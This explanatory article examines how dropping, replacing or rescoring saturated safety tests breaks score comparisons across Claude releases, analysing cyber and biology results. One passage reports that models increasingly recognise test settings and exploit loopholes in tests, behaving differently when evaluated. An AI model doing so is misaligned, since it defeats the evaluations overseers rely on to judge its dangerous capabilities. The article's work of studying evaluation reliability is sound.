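# How replacing saturated safety tests breaks comparisons between AI model generations

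## What makes the scores of two model releases comparable

Developers of large AI models test each major new model for dangerous abilities and publish the results. Readers can tell how fast such an ability is growing by comparing a model's results with its predecessor's, as long as the developer gave both models the same test under the same conditions. Once new models score close to the maximum, developers drop the test, replace it with a harder one or change its scoring, and readers can no longer compare later results with earlier ones.

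### Cards, tests and thresholds

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company offered only to selected partners, runs to more than 240 pages and covers subjects from virology to the model's own welfare. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) found in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that OpenAI presented GPT-3 and GPT-4 in research papers but covered other models of the family in a mixture of model pages, release notes and system cards. A reader comparing two generations may therefore not find the same kind of document for both.

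A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in cyberattack, biology or automated AI research. Many of these tests are automated, meaning that the model answers questions or works through tasks with software tools, and a program marks the outcome. Other tests need people. In an uplift trial, experimenters compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model and grade the help they got. Automated tests are better suited to producing comparable scores across many releases because a developer can repeat them on every new model at little cost.

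Developers use the test results to decide whether a model requires stronger safeguards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one. These frameworks define thresholds, which are capability levels at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards, and commit the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one. For instance, one of Anthropic's thresholds covers any model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them.

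No test score directly shows whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so developers have relied on rule-out tests. These consist of tasks that any model above the threshold should be able to do, so a model that fails them is presumably below it. A model that passes may be above the threshold or may just be good at the tasks. After Mythos Preview passed the marks for top human performance on Anthropic's automated research tasks, the company stopped counting those tasks as evidence that the model was below the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

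A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a paper from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and others, cites a study that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that saturation happens gradually. Once every new model solves the easy items, differences in score come only from the shrinking set of items that some models still fail. Differences in score on a 100-task test may thus depend on only ten or fifteen tasks well before anyone calls the test saturated.

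Developers have good reasons to replace tests. A saturated score gives almost no information about the next model. Answers also leak into training data, which is why Anthropic stresses that the sequences in one of its newer biology tasks are unpublished. Some tasks turn out to be faulty. Anthropic withdrew a set of short computational biology tasks over concerns about their specifications and scoring. Running old tests also takes staff and computing time that a developer may prefer to spend on harder ones.

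A saturated test can still provide some information about how models differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts, the full records of how two models solved the same task, and included only tasks that both models had solved correctly. The comparisons predicted ability on harder tasks with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of earlier ones. But judge models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method failed at a jump in capability, when it would have been most useful.

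### What has to stay fixed

A series is a sequence of scores from successive models on the same test, run and scored the same way. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that sharing a benchmark name is not enough to make two scores comparable. Applied to successive releases, their conditions for comparability cover the tasks, the scoring rule, the elicitation, the model snapshot and the reported statistic.

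The scores of two releases are comparable only if both models were given the same tasks and the tasks drew on the same information. Zhu and colleagues give the example of BrowseComp, a test in which a model researches questions on the live web. Search results change over time, so a model tested a year later faces a somewhat different test even though the questions are the same.

The scoring rule determines what counts as success. A provider's content filter may reject a request before the model generates anything, and a scorer that checks only final answers will record this as a failure by the model. Filters are likely to reject questions about weapons or hacking most often, so on tests of these topics, a release with a stricter filter could score lower even if the model is no less capable.

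Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts and budget of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. It can affect a score more than the choice of model does. On a task of speeding up computer code, Anthropic measured a 190-fold speedup for Claude Opus 4.6 with its standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. Mythos Preview, the newer model, reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold, which is about twice what Opus 4.6 achieved with the standard scaffold but less than it achieved with the experimental one.

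A snapshot is one saved version of a model during or after training, and several snapshots may share one product name. Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview. It ran the slower uplift trials and red teaming on an earlier snapshot, which it judged comparable to the released model based on the automated scores. The results under one name in one card can therefore come from different versions. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of eight transitions between releases of open-source chat models, concludes that trustworthiness test scores do not transfer from one release of a named line to the next. It advises developers to print the exact version and evaluation date next to each score.

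A change in the reported statistic is easy to overlook because the test itself stays the same. Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt, and pass@30 is the chance that it solves the task at least once in thirty. If a model has a 10% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Reporting the highest of several scores also raises the result, but by less. For its automated chemical and biological tests, Anthropic reports the highest score across snapshots as an estimate of the model's ceiling. This is sensible for a safety test, but scores vary by chance, so the highest of eight tends to exceed the highest of three even when the snapshots are equally able. To compare these maxima across releases, each should come from about the same number of snapshots.

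### How a series breaks

A series can end, or lose its meaning, in six ways:

1. The developer drops the test. Anthropic left out of the Mythos Preview card all chemical and biological tests that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already saturated.
2. The developer swaps the test for another. In the same card expert red teaming took the place of an automated set of "creative biology" questions, so grades from specialists succeeded a machine-marked score.
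3. The developer shortens the test. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges of Cybench, a public hacking test, because of infrastructure constraints, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the card's cyber chapter. A percentage over 35 challenges belongs only in a series over the same 35.
4. The developer rescores the test. A corrected answer key or a stricter marker can move every score although no model has changed.
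5. The developer runs the test with a different budget. In an uplift trial on virology, participants had 16 hours of work in every group, but the groups with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had three days in which to fit them and the groups in the earlier Opus 4.5 trial had four. Anthropic warns that this may explain some of the differences.
6. The developer redefines the threshold. The scores survive and the verdict changes. Anthropic reworded its former "AI R&D-4" threshold to fit the risk it had in mind, and believes that the new version would include several past models.

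What a reader can do about a break in comparability depends on whether the developer announced it. Ideally, the developer also repairs it. Anthropic discovered that its test software had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context, the text a model can take in at once, although they could handle a million. It re-ran Opus 4.6 without the fault and printed the updated scores beside those of Mythos Preview. Readers who return to a document can also see corrections made after publication. Six days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the stated token budget for one run from one million to unlimited. A changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 changes a score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The difference is trivial, but anyone building a series of scores needs to know which version of a card a number came from.

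Outsiders cannot tell the reason for other changes, such as a missing score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 come without scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge on which many leading models score above 90. Saturation is the obvious explanation, but a developer may also omit a test for strategic reasons, such as cost or product positioning, and the missing score looks the same in each case.

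The snapshot behind a product name is even harder to check. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models over the internet and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer is the one in the safety documentation. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" continuously available since May 2024 while putting a succession of model versions behind it. A researcher who tries to repair a comparison by retesting last year's model under last year's name may therefore be testing a different model.

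Zhu's *Silent Revision* compared successive versions of safety frameworks, which set the thresholds for judging scores, with the developers' own accounts of what they had changed. On a strict reading, the accounts did not identify 64% of the material changes. On a lenient reading, which accepts a mention of the general class of commitment, the figure was 30%. The strict reading also found that the accounts missed 70% of changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. The study excludes system cards, and language models rather than independent human coders did the reliability checks, so the percentages don't give a precise rate of unannounced changes to tests. Still, a reader who relies on a developer's summary will miss many changes to the commitments against which the developer judges the scores.

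Changes in the models can also break comparisons. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Even if a developer holds every test condition constant, the scores of two generations may not be comparable, because one model may have detected the test and behaved differently.

### Three models and two tests

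The following numbers are invented. Models A, B and C are successive releases, and each score is the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt. After C, the developer stops running or reporting the old test and introduces a harder one.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | not run |
| B | 88 | not run |
| C | 99 | 31 |

On the old test, B scored 26 points higher than A, and C scored 11 points higher than B. The smaller second gain doesn't show that progress slowed, because B had only 12 points left to gain. A model slightly better than B and a model vastly better than B could both have scored 99, as C did. The old test therefore shows that C solved more of its tasks than B did, but hardly anything about how much more able C is.

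C's score of 31 on the new test doesn't show how much C improved on B either. It can't be compared with the 99 on the old test, because the tasks are different, and no other model has taken the new test. The table is consistent with B scoring 30 on the new test, which would make C one point better, or 0, which would make C 31 points better. It is also consistent with B scoring higher than C, if the new test draws on skills in which C got worse.

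To relate the two sets of scores, readers need a bridge, which means running the same models on both the old and the new test. C has already taken both, but it makes a poor bridge because a score of 99 fits such a wide range of abilities. B is a better candidate. Running a new test on older models is called back-filling. Suppose the developer does this with B, and B scores 9.

C now scores 22 points higher than B on a test where neither model is near the maximum, and it solves more than three times as many tasks. The 22-point figure is a rough estimate. If the new test has 100 tasks and the two results vary independently, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 points. The difference also depends on the conditions of the rerun. If the developer gave C new tools but ran B with the tools available when B was released, some of the 22 points come from the tools.

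The new score does not show whether progress sped up. B scored 26 points higher than A on the old test, and C scored 22 points higher than B on the new one, but B's scores of 88 and 9 on the two tests are not enough to convert points on one into points on the other. Statistical methods such as item response theory, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses to put models and benchmarks on a common scale, estimate that conversion from many models and many tests. Running A on the new test would allow a comparison in the same units. If A scored 2, the steps would be 7 and 22 points, and the second would look about three times as large as the first. But a score of 2 is almost at the bottom of the scale, and a much weaker A might have scored nearly the same.

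## Anthropic's cyber tests: Cybench and what followed it

In February 2026 Anthropic declared its main public hacking test, Cybench, saturated, and by May it had stopped running it. It now uses four other tests to compare Claude models. This comparison matters more for cyberattack than for most dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic's safety framework sets no capability threshold for cyberattack, and without one the obvious way to judge a new model's score is against the previous model's. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic explained that it had set no threshold because it was too unsure whether a single cyberattack could do catastrophic damage, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in losses or thousands of deaths. It said it would keep testing and adjust its safeguards to the results.

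### The tests in five system cards

The table lists every cyber test that has its own score in the cards for five models. "New" marks a test's first appearance in these cards, and "back-filled" marks a score that Anthropic published only with a later model. "Chart only" means that the card shows the result in a chart but not in the text. Scores for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 come from runs without the safeguards that block hacking requests.

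| Test and statistic | Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Mythos Preview (Apr 2026) | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, solved within 30 attempts | chart only, 13 tasks | kept: 13 of 13 | dropped | – | – |
| Crypto, same statistic | chart only, 18 tasks | kept: 16 of 18 | dropped | – | – |
| Pwn, same statistic | chart only, 7 tasks | kept: 5 of 7 | dropped | – | – |
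| Rev, same statistic | chart only, 6 tasks | kept: 6 of 6 | dropped | – | – |
| Network, same statistic | chart only, 6 tasks | kept: 5 of 5 | dropped | – | – |
| Cybench, pass@1 | 82%, 39 tasks | kept: 93%, 37 tasks | kept: 100%, 35 tasks | dropped | – |
| CyberGym, pass@1 on 1,507 tasks | 50.6% (1,505 tasks, mean of five runs) | kept: 66.6% | kept: 83% | kept: 78.8% | kept: 83.8% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 trials | – | back-filled, chart only | new: 70.8% (later rerun) | kept: 8.8% | kept: at or above Mythos Preview |
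| ExploitBench, mean steps completed out of 16 | – | – | back-filled: 9.90 | new: 5.56 | kept: 10.75 |
| OSS-Fuzz, share of about 830 targets with any success | – | – | back-filled: 76.7% | new: 61.5% | kept: 80.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 came out between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. This section includes its scores where Anthropic printed them beside those of Opus 4.8.

### Cybench and the five challenge categories

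Cybench consists of 40 challenges from four "capture the flag" competitions. In these competitions, the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable program and proves success by retrieving a hidden string, which a computer can check. Anthropic gave its models a code editor and a terminal on a system with standard security tools, and added harder challenges it had built with outside experts.

The Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards sort the challenges by skill. Web challenges involve flaws in web applications, crypto challenges involve flaws in encryption, and pwn challenges involve flaws in software on a remote server. In rev challenges, the model works out what a compiled program does, and in network challenges, it moves through several connected machines. Cybench tasks count towards both these categories and the separate Cybench score, so the two sets of results overlap.

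The category results use pass@30, and Opus 4.6 solved 45 of 49 challenges by that measure. Anthropic describes 58 challenges in the five categories but gives results for 49, without explaining the difference. The Opus 4.5 results add up to 50 because the network category had six challenges then and five in the next card. In that category, a single challenge changes the score by 17 to 20 percentage points.

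Anthropic singled out the network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to solve any of them without assistance, and three months later Opus 4.6 solved all five. Because the category went from its first unassisted success to its maximum score in one release, the results give almost no record of how the ability grew.

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated all its current cyber tests. It cited scores of about 100% on Cybench at pass@30 and 66% on CyberGym at pass@1, and wrote that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". The scores support this conclusion for Cybench and three of the five challenge categories, but not for crypto, pwn or CyberGym. Opus 4.6 failed two crypto and two pwn challenges in all 30 attempts. Those four presumably came from Anthropic's own harder set, since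 the model solved every Cybench task it was tested on at least once. It also failed about a third of the CyberGym tasks, and the next model scored 16 points higher on that benchmark.

All five categories are missing from the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic writes that the model saturated "nearly all" of its capture-the-flag tests, so the company had evidently run at least some of them and chose not to publish the scores. It preferred to report work on real software and was considering whether to keep publishing results from such tests. The scores would still have been informative, because Opus 4.6 had failed four challenges and an outsider cannot tell how many of those Mythos Preview solved. The card's closest substitute for the network category is a set of tests that outside testers ran on simulated company networks, and it describes the results mostly as networks completed or not completed.

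### The last Cybench scores

Anthropic kept Cybench for one system card longer than the categories. Over the benchmark's last three appearances, it cut the number of tasks from 39 to 37 to 35 and also changed the scoring. These changes affected the results for Opus 4.5, which had a pass@1 of 0.82 in its own system card but 0.79 in the next, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.93.

Removing two tasks cannot account for the drop from 0.82 to 0.79. A score of 0.82 over 39 tasks is equivalent to solving about 32 of them. Even if Opus 4.5 had solved both removed tasks every time, it would still have solved about 30 of the remaining 37, or 0.81. Anthropic may have run the model again, used another snapshot or marked the answers differently. The 37 tasks may also include the one it left out in November, in which case it removed three of the earlier tasks instead of two. In the card, Anthropic says it left tasks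 out because of infrastructure and lack of time, but does not mention the changed score.

Below the Cybench chart in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic notes that its scores may differ from earlier ones because it found that the grader had marked some successful submissions as failures. Correcting this error on the same attempts can only raise a score, so any older scores that changed had been too low. Anthropic gives the corrected scores for three older models only in the chart and does not state in the text how many attempts it regraded as successes.

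Even an exact corrected score would not isolate the effect of the regrading, because the test lost another two tasks at the same time. Depending on how each model had done on those two, dropping them could alone have moved Opus 4.5's score from 0.79 to anywhere between about 0.78 and 0.84, and Opus 4.6's to anywhere between 0.93 and 0.98. To separate the two effects, a reader would need the old and new marking on the same 35 tasks.

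Grading errors of this type matter most near the top of the scale. When a model fails half of its attempts, a few successes wrongly marked as failures barely change its score. At a score of 0.93, only seven attempts in a hundred count as failures, and such errors may account for many of them. Some of the headroom that Cybench seemed to have in February may therefore have come from grading errors.

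The headline Cybench scores are also hard to compare because they use different statistics. Both cards that contain the five categories use pass@30 for the categories and pass@1 for the detailed Cybench result, but the Opus 4.6 card's summary of cyber risks gives Cybench at pass@30. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports only pass@1. A reader who compares the headline figures of about 100% and 100% might conclude that nothing changed. But Opus 4.6 needed multiple attempts to solve some challenges, while Mythos Preview solved every challenge each time, so the pass@1 score rose from 93% to 100%.

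That last result comes from ten attempts at each of 35 challenges, or 350 attempts without a failure. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/350), or about 0.9%. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts has a 70% chance of succeeding in all 350. So if a later model had also scored 100%, the two models' failure rates could have differed by a factor of ten or more, and their scores would still have been identical.

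Assuming independence is also generous, because ten attempts at one challenge share whatever makes that challenge hard. Taken alone, ten successes in a row only bound the failure rate on that challenge at about 26%. More attempts would not help measure abilities that the 35 challenges do not require. By this point Anthropic had concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about its best models, and another year of results would have added only more perfect scores.

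### CyberGym as a bridge

CyberGym already appeared in the Opus 4.5 card, among the general capability results. Of the current tests, only CyberGym has scores for several models that were also tested on Cybench. A model gets a real open-source project and a general description of a known flaw in it, and has to reproduce the flaw. The first three cards used nearly the same settings: one attempt per task, default effort, no extended thinking, and a tool that let the model reason between steps. The number of tasks rose from 1,505 to 1,507. Opus 4.5's score hardly changed, from 50.6% in its own card to 51.0% in the next.

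Four models have scores on both tests, which makes a usable bridge.

| Model | Cybench, pass@1 | Gain | CyberGym, pass@1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | – | 29.8% | – |
| Opus 4.5 | 79% | 19 | 51.0% | 21.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 93% | 14 | 66.6% | 15.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 100% | 7 | 83.1% | 16.5 |

The gains on the two tests are nearly the same size for the first two steps but differ on the third. For the Cybench gain to match the CyberGym gain on that step, Mythos Preview would have needed to score about 108%. Opus 4.6, like model B in the invented example, had left too little room for improvement, only 7 points. Changes to Cybench's tasks and marking make even the last gain on Cybench uncertain.

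CyberGym may be approaching its own limit. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview. If results on the 1,507 tasks are independent, the 95% interval for that difference extends about 2.7 points either way, so the test does not separate the two models. Rerunning a model can produce a gap of the same size: Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% in its own card and 78.1% in the Mythos 5 card. Anthropic also counts how often a model causes any crash in the target program, even if it is not the intended one. Mythos 5 did so on 99.4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 97.1%, so that measure has almost no room left to show improvement.

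From Opus 4.8 onwards, readers also have to check whether a score was measured with safeguards on or off. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0% of the flaws and Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.1%, because the newer model's safeguards block more. With safeguards off, Anthropic measured 78.8% for Opus 4.8 and 73.1% for Opus 4.7, which shows that the newer model is more capable. Only the scores with safeguards off continue the series from the earlier cards.

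### Firefox 147

The Firefox test grew out of practical work by Anthropic and Mozilla, the browser's maker, which had found and patched several flaws in version 147. Opus 4.6 had turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made this task a formal test. A model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered and tries to exploit them in the browser's JavaScript engine, without the outer layers of protection that a real browser has. There are five trials for each group, or 250 in total. Each trial scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for a full exploit.

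Unlike the invented test in the previous section, this one had comparison scores from the start, because Anthropic also ran it on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview card shows those results only in charts. The Opus 4.8 card gives most of the scores in its text, but its scores for Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 come from newer runs and differ slightly from the original ones.

| Model | Full exploit | At least partial control |
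|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 8.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 35.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 86.8% |

Opus 4.8 trails Mythos Preview by 62 points on full exploits but by only 18 on partial control. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, full exploits rose by fewer than 8 points, while partial control rose by almost 34. Full exploits were still too rare in those two models to show much of the improvement. Anthropic reports both grades, which keeps the series useful for longer than either grade would alone.

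Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes in the 250 trials relied on the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model had started from. The headline score therefore mainly measures how reliably a model recognises and exploits those two flaws. Treating the trials as independent would give Mythos Preview a margin of error of about 6 points either way, but that margin would apply only to repeat runs of this test, not to performance on other flaws in other software.

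Anthropic also ran a variant of the test without the crashes caused by these two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, so its lead does not depend only on them. Across both versions, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two flaws, even though they were the easiest to exploit. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had correctly identified them as the best candidates but could not finish exploiting them, and that it explored the other crashes more thoroughly once they were removed. If so, a model can score lower on the standard version because it judged well where to start. Even if this explanation is wrong, the reversal is a reason not to read small differences among weak models as differences in skill.

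### ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz

Both tests that first appear in the Opus 4.8 card give credit for intermediate steps. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. It divides an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and a program verifies each one. This leaves more room than a pass-or-fail test for scores to differ, both among models that never complete an attack and among models that often do but miss steps on other flaws.

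Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 steps, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview, 5.56 for Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the 10.75 average, the test software prompted Mythos 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Without that prompt, it averaged 10.44 steps. The results table does not show whether the other models received the prompt, so the like-for-like lead of Mythos 5 over Mythos Preview is 0.85 steps if Mythos Preview received it and 0.54 if it did not.

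Anthropic also ran five trials per flaw for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, but three for the other two models. Extra trials do not bias an average, but they would inflate any measure that credits a model with everything it achieved across its trials. To measure the share of steps completed on each flaw, Anthropic therefore drew three trials at random from every model. Mythos 5 reached 78%, Mythos Preview 69% and Opus 4.8 40%. Anthropic warns that its scores may not match those on public leaderboards, where models may run with their safeguards on.

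OSS-Fuzz, an internal test named after a Google project that searches open-source software for faults, measures whether a model can find flaws as well as exploit them. The model gets a starting point in a fully patched program and no hint about where a flaw might be. The current version has about 830 starting points in 228 projects and grades results on five levels, from causing a memory error to taking control of the program. Anthropic describes these targets as a harder subset than before, so scores from earlier versions would not be directly comparable.

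The two cards that report the test contradict each other about Opus 4.8. Anthropic writes in the Opus 4.8 card that the model failed to score on 61.5% of targets, but in the Mythos 5 card that it scored on 61.5%. The later version is more likely to be right, because Anthropic repeats it in a chart caption and the two cards otherwise agree. Both imply that Mythos Preview scored on 76.7% of targets, and both report that Opus 4.8 reached at least the second grade on about 18%. Mythos 5 scored on 80.0% of targets, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is 18.5 points if the later version is right and 41.5 points if the earlier one is.

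Mythos 5 reached the top grade on 13 of OSS-Fuzz's roughly 830 targets and Mythos Preview on 12, while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 never reached it. That leaves much room for improvement, so OSS-Fuzz could still distinguish models after CyberGym no longer does.

### How far back the new series reach

CyberGym has the longest series, with scores for eight Claude models from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5, including four successive Opus releases. The Firefox test covers six, beginning with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. OSS-Fuzz covers four: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models. The Mythos 5 card reports ExploitBench scores for three Claude models tested without safeguards. OSS-Fuzz and ExploitBench each cover at most two generations of any model line, and neither includes a model from 2025. CyberGym is the only one of the four tests with scores for both Opus 4.5 and the newest of these models.

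Plotting any of these series by release date produces a misleading dip. Mythos Preview came out before Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 but scores higher than both, so CyberGym scores would appear to fall from 83.1% to 73.1% and then recover. The scores make more sense as separate lines for the Opus models, which anyone can use, and the restricted Mythos models. Successive Opus models scored 51.0%, 66.6%, 73.1% and 78.8%, while the Mythos models scored 83.1% and 83.8%.

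Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has the same underlying model, but its safeguards pass hacking requests to Opus 4.8. They flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, and Anthropic therefore publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The Opus 4.8 score applies to public users whose requests the safeguards catch, while the Mythos 5 score is the relevant one for judging what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards.

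Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8 on every current test, but the size of its lead varies widely. The lead is 4 or 5 points on CyberGym, 15 on OSS-Fuzz, and either 18 or 62 on the Firefox test, depending on the grade. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview completed almost 1.8 times as many steps as Opus 4.8. These figures are consistent, since the tests differ in difficulty and in the skills they require. Any estimate of how fast Claude's hacking ability is growing should therefore specify the test and the grade, because a reader who switches tests partway through can get almost any rate of growth.

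## Anthropic's chemical and biological tests from Opus 4.5 onward

When its cyber tests saturated, Anthropic turned to harder automated tests. In biology, it has relied more on people, through expert red teaming and uplift trials. Only three of the automated biology tests in the Opus 4.5 card were still in use in September 2026. Anthropic has no series of automated chemical tests, and it ran no chemical tests of its own for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It had two specialists in chemical weapons defence probe Mythos Preview but skipped that step for Opus 4.8.

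### The automated tests in five cards

The table uses the same labels as the table of cyber tests. Its last column covers Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026 together with Fable 5.1, a more heavily safeguarded version for general use.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | listed, no score | dropped | – | – | – |
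| LAB-Bench, four parts | 0.69 to 0.91 | dropped | – | – | – |
| Bioinformatics | 0.737 | dropped | – | – | – |
| Creative biology | 0.524 | kept: 0.603 | dropped | – | – |
| Short computational biology tasks, thresholds passed | 3 of 6 | kept: 6 of 6 | dropped | – | – |
| BioMysteryBench | – | new: above expert baseline | absent | general capability test only | general capability test only |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.845 | kept: 0.79 | kept: 0.81 | kept: 0.77 | kept: 0.81 |
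| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.912 | kept: 0.91 | kept: 0.94 | kept: 0.89 | kept: 0.87 |
| Multimodal virology | 0.477 | kept: 0.483 | kept: 0.574 | kept: 0.470 | updated version: 0.58 |
| DNA screening evasion, targets passed | none | none reliably | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| RNA sequence task, prediction score | back-filled, chart only | back-filled, chart only | new: 0.768 | kept: 0.786 | kept |
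| Capsid prediction, reasoning only | – | back-filled, chart only | back-filled: 0.837 | new: 0.798 | kept |

In the long-form tasks, a model plans a complex piece of laboratory work from start to finish. The multimodal test consists of virology questions with images, and a model earns credit only if it selects every correct answer and no wrong ones. The screening test measures whether a model can get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders.

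### Three reasons for leaving tests out

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gives three reasons for omitting tests: Opus 4.5 had saturated some of them, red teaming had superseded the creative biology questions, and the short computational biology tasks had faults. An outsider can check part of the saturation claim, very little of the red-teaming claim, and none of the claim about faults.

Anthropic does not name the saturated tests. It had already left them out of the Opus 4.6 card, so they are probably the three that disappeared between November and February: the knowledge questions, LAB-Bench and the bioinformatics test. LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored 0.907 on LAB-Bench's protocol questions, 0.852 on DNA sequences, 0.758 on cloning and 0.692 on reading figures. The model scored 0.737 on the bioinformatics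 test.

Most of these scores are well short of the maximum. Anthropic seems to call a test saturated once models pass its human baseline, since it adds in the Opus 4.6 card that the omitted tests could no longer rule a capability in or out. Opus 4.5 had passed the baseline on bioinformatics and three parts of LAB-Bench, but not on the figure questions. Anthropic had also reported the figure questions among its general capability results, and still did so in the Opus 4.8 card. It published no Opus 4.5 score for the knowledge questions, so they can't be checked.

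The creative biology test was still useful for comparing models, because scores were neither near the maximum nor levelling off. Opus 4.6 failed about 40% of the questions, and its 8-point gain over Opus 4.5 was twice the previous gain. Models had long since passed the human baseline of 14%, which came from biologists with doctorates who answered a subset of the questions. Anthropic had never used the test as a strong rule-out, and described it as a weak signal of whether models were getting substantially better than their predecessors.

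Whether red teaming supersedes such a test is a matter of judgement. Unlike a fixed question set, red teaming lets experts ask follow-up questions and notice plans that would fail in practice. But the red teaming reported before April 2026 was hard to compare across models. One expert spent two days with Opus 4.5, more than a dozen experts tested Opus 4.6, and Anthropic described both exercises without numerical ratings. It first published ratings on a fixed scale for Mythos Preview, just as the old test series ended.

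Results on the computational biology tasks rose sharply just before Anthropic withdrew them. Opus 4.5 passed the same three of six thresholds as earlier models, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was the first to pass all six. In April the company cited concerns about the tasks' specifications and scoring but did not describe the faults or publish corrected scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the jump from three to six was real.

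Anthropic adds that the omitted tests had played only a very limited role in earlier assessments. That fits Opus 4.6, for which the company relied mainly on uplift trials and red teaming, better than it fits Opus 4.5. Anthropic's summary of the evidence on Opus 4.5's more dangerous capabilities named two tests on which the model remained below the rule-out threshold, including the short computational biology tasks.

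BioMysteryBench, a test of general computational biology on which Opus 4.6 beat human experts, is missing from the Mythos Preview card, and none of the stated reasons clearly explains its absence. A version called BioMysteryBench Verified appears in the Opus 4.8 card among the general life-science tests.

### Scores above their own benchmark

Anthropic kept three automated tests in the Mythos Preview card and says it did not modify them. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two long-form virology tasks, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for Opus 4.6. On the multimodal test, Mythos Preview scored 0.574 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.483. Anthropic considers a long-form score notable if it is above 0.80, and a multimodal score notable if it is at least 0.221, the average for human experts.

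Comparing a model with such a benchmark is of little use once several generations have passed it. The multimodal series is still useful for comparing models, because most of the scale lies above the experts' average. Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 stayed within 3 points of each other over half a year, scoring 0.477, 0.483, 0.50 and 0.470. The larger step to Mythos Preview brought a score 7 points above the best of them.

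The long-form scores are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 on the first task, below Sonnet 4.5 (0.89) and Opus 4.5 (0.845). The April card compares it only with Opus 4.6, which scored just below 0.80, so a reader could mistake 0.81 for the first score above 0.80. Scores on this task have drifted downwards since 2025, even though the models have improved on most other biology tests.

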